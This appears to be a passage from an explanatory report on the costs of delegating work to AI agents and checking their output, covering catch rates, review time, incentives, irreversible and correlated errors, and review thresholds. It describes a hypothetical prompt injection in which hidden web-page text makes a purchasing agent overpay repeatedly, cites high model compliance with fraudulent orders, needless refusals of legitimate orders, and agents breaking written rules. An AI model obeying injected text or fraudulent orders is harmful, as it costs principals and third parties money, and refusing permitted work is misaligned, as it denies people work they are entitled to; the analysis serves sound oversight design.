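| 30% of errors | Below $429 | $429 to $830 | Above $830 |

The word "never" appears because an agent with a good checker makes fewer errors than the person and costs less to run. This holds when the checker catches more than about 61% of errors. The dermatologists described earlier caught 34% of a model's errors. At that rate, with a loss of $5,000, the checked agent would cost about $175 and the person $120. A principal who overestimates the catch rate could easily choose the wrong option.

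### What checking does to the savings

Checking the result is the largest item in the $13.20. Even if the agent were free, the total would fall only to $12.20. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this will become typical, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied a similar calculation to real office work in *GDPval*. GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a legal document or a spreadsheet. In one of their scenarios, an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task alone if the draft isn't good enough.

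OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but this compares only working time and leaves out the review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that with review and redone work included, OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-5 was 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a draft took 109. An expert who accepts half the drafts and redoes the rest therefore needs 109 + 0.5 × 404 = 311 minutes per task, which is 1.3 times faster than working alone.

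GPT-5 is more than a year old, and experts would presumably accept more drafts from a current model. Even if they accepted every draft, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times, according to Lijo. Any further speedup would require quicker or fewer reviews. The GDPval estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, so they probably overstate the benefit of using the model in jobs where such mistakes can happen.

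### When the worker's best choice hurts the employer

The person who decides whether to check the work may face different costs from the principal. Suppose an error costs a company $500 but costs the employee responsible only $100, in extra work and a worse appraisal. If the employee cares about the cost of the work as much as the company does, delegating a task costs them $6 without a check and $8.88 with one. So they skip the check, and the company pays $26 per task instead of $13.20.

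A one-dollar change in what an error costs the employee can reverse their decision about whether to check. They skip the check at $173 and do it at $174, which cuts the share of tasks with an error from 5% to 1.08%.

Huang and colleagues study this conflict in general. In their model, both worker and employer judge an option by its *utility*:

U = bP − ℓ(1 − P) − kE

P is the chance of success, b the benefit of success, ℓ the loss from failure, and E the cost of the work, including any checking. The worker and the employer each have their own b and ℓ. For the worker, k is 1; for the employer, it is how much of the worker's cost the employer also bears. The worker picks the option that gives them the highest utility.

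In the main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the worker's cost of effort. If a worker is too poor at checking the AI's work for checking to be worthwhile, delegating lowers their chance of success by 10 percentage points, an average loss of 1.4 units. They will do the task themselves if it takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, and hand it all to the AI if it takes slightly more. Two nearly identical workers can therefore have success rates of 75% and 65%. When the worker delegates, the employer loses an average of 2.6 units and saves only 0.42 in effort costs.

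Huang and colleagues prove a sudden change between doing the task and delegating it. But in their main model, a worker who already delegates checks gradually less as checking becomes less worthwhile, until they stop altogether. In the $173 example, the worker jumps from checking to not checking because the check costs $6 and can't be done in part. Many real checks are similar, since someone who reads half a contract may learn little about whether it is safe to sign.

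A better AI can lower the employer's success rate. Suppose a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time, and saving the effort of doing it is worth 1 unit to them. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating loses the worker 1.4 units through the lower success rate, so they do the task themselves. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses them only 0.7 units, so they delegate, and the employer's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The same can happen when a worker gets better at checking the AI's work, if they start delegating before they can catch enough errors. Harmful delegation is also more common when workers overestimate the AI or are short of time, since a worker who can't finish the task alone may delegate it without checking the result.

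Nobody in this model is lazy or irrational. But Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the effects visible, so the results show that these effects can happen, not how often they do. They also fitted the model to one clinician from a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched expert diagnoses in 44.7% of 38 cases. With AI help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model.

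A company can pay for checking directly. In the dollar example, a bonus of $3 per check would persuade the employee to check, and the company would still be $9.80 better off per task. However, the company has to know that the checks are real, because an employee can collect the bonus by clicking "approve" without checking. It might plant errors to see whether the employee catches them.

### Adding wrongful orders and refusals

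The comparison so far covers only legitimate orders that the agent tries to carry out. Let w be the share of orders that are wrongful, k the chance that the agent complies with one, and W the harm it does. Let r be the chance that the agent refuses a legitimate order, and N the cost of that refusal. When w is small, these failures add roughly

wkW + rN

to the cost of each order. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a fraudulent invoice for $20,000. The die game described earlier suggests rough compliance rates of 40% for people and 95% for models. Suppose also that the AI refuses 1% of legitimate orders, each of which a person then handles at an average cost of $30.

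| | Person | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from the first example (L = $500) | $30 | $26 | $13.20 |
| Wrongful compliance | $8 | $19 | $19 |
| Needless refusals | $0 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $38 | $45.30 | $32.50 |

The unchecked agent is now the most expensive option. The check doesn't reduce the cost of wrongful compliance, because work done on a fraudulent order still matches the order. If more than about 1.5 orders in 1,000 were fraudulent, the person would be cheaper than the checked agent too.

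The 95% comes from older models, so a principal should test the one they plan to use. A checker could also stop some fraudulent invoices by asking whether each order makes sense.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An average loss of $500 per error can come from two very different kinds of task. Suppose 95% of an agent's errors would cost $50 each because someone can reverse them, while the other 5% would cost $9,050 each because they are irreversible. If the office can tell in advance which tasks risk an irreversible error, it can check only those.

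| Policy | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | $26 |
| Check everything | $13.20 |
| Check only tasks that risk irreversible harm | about $8.60 |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which software rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions and a person reviews actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. It also recommends limiting how much each reviewer has to check. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that rechecking reliable parts of the work leaves less time for checking unreliable ones.

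A check can wait until after an action takes effect only if the action is reversible. Software that keeps deleted files for 30 days makes deletion reversible during that time, and may cost less than a reviewer.

### Losses that arrive together, and errors that spread

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 orders a day, each with a 5% chance of an error costing $500. The expected loss is $25,000 a day. If errors are independent, the company loses between about $18,000 and $32,000 on most days. If instead one fault causes an error in every order on one day in 20, the average loss is the same, but the company loses $500,000 on that day.

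A company with $200,000 in reserve can survive independent errors, but the shared fault would bankrupt it. The calculation should therefore include the extra harm of bankruptcy. If that harm is $1 million, it adds $50 per order (0.05 × $1,000,000 / 1,000), which is more than the rest of the cost. A company can lower the risk by capping an agent's daily spending or by introducing new software to a few customers first.

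An agent can also repeat an error many times before anyone reviews its work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a factory. Hidden text on a seller's web page tells the agent to treat a rival as unavailable, so it buys from the remaining seller at 20% above the market price 40 times before the monthly review. If each order should have cost $1,000, the factory loses $8,000. A clerk who misread the page once might have placed only one bad order and lost $200.

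A repeated error is also easier to find. A person who checks every tenth order gets four chances to notice it. If each check has an independent 80% chance of catching the error, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). In practice, someone who finds nothing odd about the price the first time may well approve it again, so a different person should do some of the checks.

Mistakes can also accumulate as one agent passes work to another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the principal wanted, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and a later agent might correct an earlier one's mistake.

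### How long to check, and how much to review

Lijo works out how long a person should spend looking for an error. Suppose a draft has a chance q of containing one, and someone who looks for it needs κ minutes on average to find it. An error costs R minutes to fix if they find it and D minutes if they don't. Starting to look is worthwhile only if

q > κ / (D − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If more drafts than that have an error, the checker should keep looking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%. That takes about nine minutes when 5% of drafts have an error and about four when 2% do, so a better model saves time but leaves the final error rate unchanged. The final work improves only when fewer than 0.85% of the model's drafts have an error, and the checker can then skip the check.

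Trusting a model too much loses more time than trusting it too little. In this example, a checker who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does can lose up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to extra errors. One who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes. By the 3/n rule, however, showing that an error rate is below 0.85% takes about 350 drafts in a row without an error.

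Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. The reviewer checked more when told that the drafts were less accurate, but it tended to check either everything or nothing. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment used one AI reviewer, so people may behave differently.

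Darapaneni and colleagues instead ask what share of an agent's actions should go without review. If u is that share, R is now the cost of a review and D the harm expected from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

R(1 − u) + Du(1 + su)

The s measures how much more harm errors do when other actions also go unreviewed. When D is smaller than R, the cost is lowest at u = (R − D) / (2sD), or at 1 if that comes to more than 1. When D is larger than R, someone should review everything. With s = 1.5, this gives:

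| Expected harm, compared with the cost of a review | Best share to leave unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 78% |
| 0.8 times | 8% |
| More than 1 times | 0% |

The text describes the top row as a ratio of one-third, but 78% fits a ratio of 0.3, and exactly one-third would give 67%. The result is sensitive to small differences in the ratio, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured these quantities in a real system.

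They also assume that a review prevents all harm. If a review prevented only a third of the harm, the best unreviewed share in the middle row would rise from 8% to about 31%, because each review would achieve less for the same money. That higher share doesn't mean it is safe to let the agent act alone. Giving the task to a person, an option the formula leaves out, may be better.

### Letting confident answers through

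An office can also use a score to choose which answers a person reviews. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested this on questions about company financial reports. One AI model wrote an answer, and another scored it and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. Answers that scored above a threshold went out without human review, and the rest went to a person.

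The score alone was a poor guide to which answers to release. Rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row handled 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, above the 5% limit. Requiring several perfect scores in a row met the limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

In Cho and Sun's method, experts first mark a sample of answers. The method then approves a threshold for releasing answers without review only if the marks can keep the chance of approving one that breaks the 5% limit to at most 10%. With 1,000 marked answers, the approved thresholds let through an average of 2.5% of answers without review. With 5,000, the average rose to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

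The AI stayed the same, so the increase came from better evidence. Cho and Sun repeated the procedure 30 times for each sample size. They could approve a rule in only three of the 30 attempts with 1,000 marked answers, but they approved the same rule in 29 attempts with 5,000. That rule always released 25% of answers. It looked unproven with the smaller sample because it would have released few of the marked answers.

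The closer an error rate is to the limit, the more marked answers it takes to show that the rate is below it. In a simulation, Cho and Sun needed 600 marked answers when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. On the hardest financial questions, 800 marked answers weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, though the best rule's error rate was about 1.5%.

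The marks in this study came mostly from an answer key that the researchers had corrected, so real experts might disagree more. Marking 5,000 answers also takes a lot of time. If marking takes as long as answering, an office that releases a quarter of its answers would have to handle about 20,000 more questions to recover that time. The guarantee applies only while both models stay the same and new questions resemble the old ones, so a software update could mean starting again.

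### When the costs are guesses

Such calculations can make guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody knows what a misleading letter to a customer costs, and the cost may depend on who reads it. Lijo therefore reports the break-even cost and lets readers judge whether an error would cost them more or less than that. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error costs less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03).

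Knowing the break-even cost is often enough to make the choice. In the first example, a hospital doesn't need to know whether a wrong dose costs $5,000 or $500,000, because both figures are far above the break-even cost of $173, so the check is worth paying for. The break-even cost helps less when it falls within the plausible range of costs for an error. The principal can then run a trial or choose the option that does least badly across the range. The catch rate deserves particular attention because it can change which option is best and the principal can measure it.

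### Averages and disasters

The expected cost is the same for a sure loss of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million. Most people and companies would rather take the sure loss, and they have good reason to if losing $100 million would ruin them. Including the harm of bankruptcy in the calculation accounts for part of this preference, but it requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

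Such estimates are often very weak. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No office can test an AI agent for nearly that long, so it is better to limit what the agent can do. For example, a $1,000 limit on each payment prevents the agent from losing $100 million in one payment, whatever its error rate.

### Limits instead of prices

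Some harms don't seem to belong in a cost-benefit calculation. A benefits office shouldn't deny a disabled person money they are entitled to, even if the error would save more than it costs. A principal can set limits on such harms, rule out every option that breaks one, and then choose the cheapest of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as this kind of hard limit, and Cho and Sun's 5% limit works the same way. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the law may require a person to review certain decisions, whatever the cost.

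Limits still involve difficult choices, and they have to apply to people too. In the first example, a limit of 1.5% errors would rule out the person, who errs 2% of the time, but allow the checked agent, which errs 1.08% of the time. A limit of 1% would rule out all three options. The principal would then have to weigh harm against cost again to decide whether to find a better check, stop offering the service or accept a higher limit.

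A principal can ban certain acts outright, such as deleting the only copy of a medical record, without estimating an agent's error rate. The principal still has to make sure that the software enforces the ban, since agents sometimes break written rules.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The cheapest option overall can leave some people worse off. This can happen if a company pays for the work in the first example but its customers bear the $500 loss from each error.

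| | Company pays | Customers lose on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| AI, unchecked | $1 | $25 | $26 |
| AI, checked | $7.80 | $5.40 | $13.20 |

Replacing the person with an unchecked agent lowers the total cost by $4, because the company gains $19 while its customers lose $15. The company could compensate them and still come out ahead, but in this calculation it has no incentive to. Using an agent and checking its work is better for both the company and its customers than using a person, but a company that considered only its own costs would skip the check to save another $6.80. Liability rules can correct this only where they make the company bear the customers' losses.

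A principal should therefore add up the gains and losses separately for each group affected, including people who never dealt with the company. In the factory example, the rival seller lost 40 orders without having agreed to anything. The employees whose work the agent takes over should also be counted, since the $20 that the company saves may have been part of someone's wages. From the separate totals, the principal can see who would need compensation or a say in the decision, but people will still disagree about how much one group's gain can justify another's loss.
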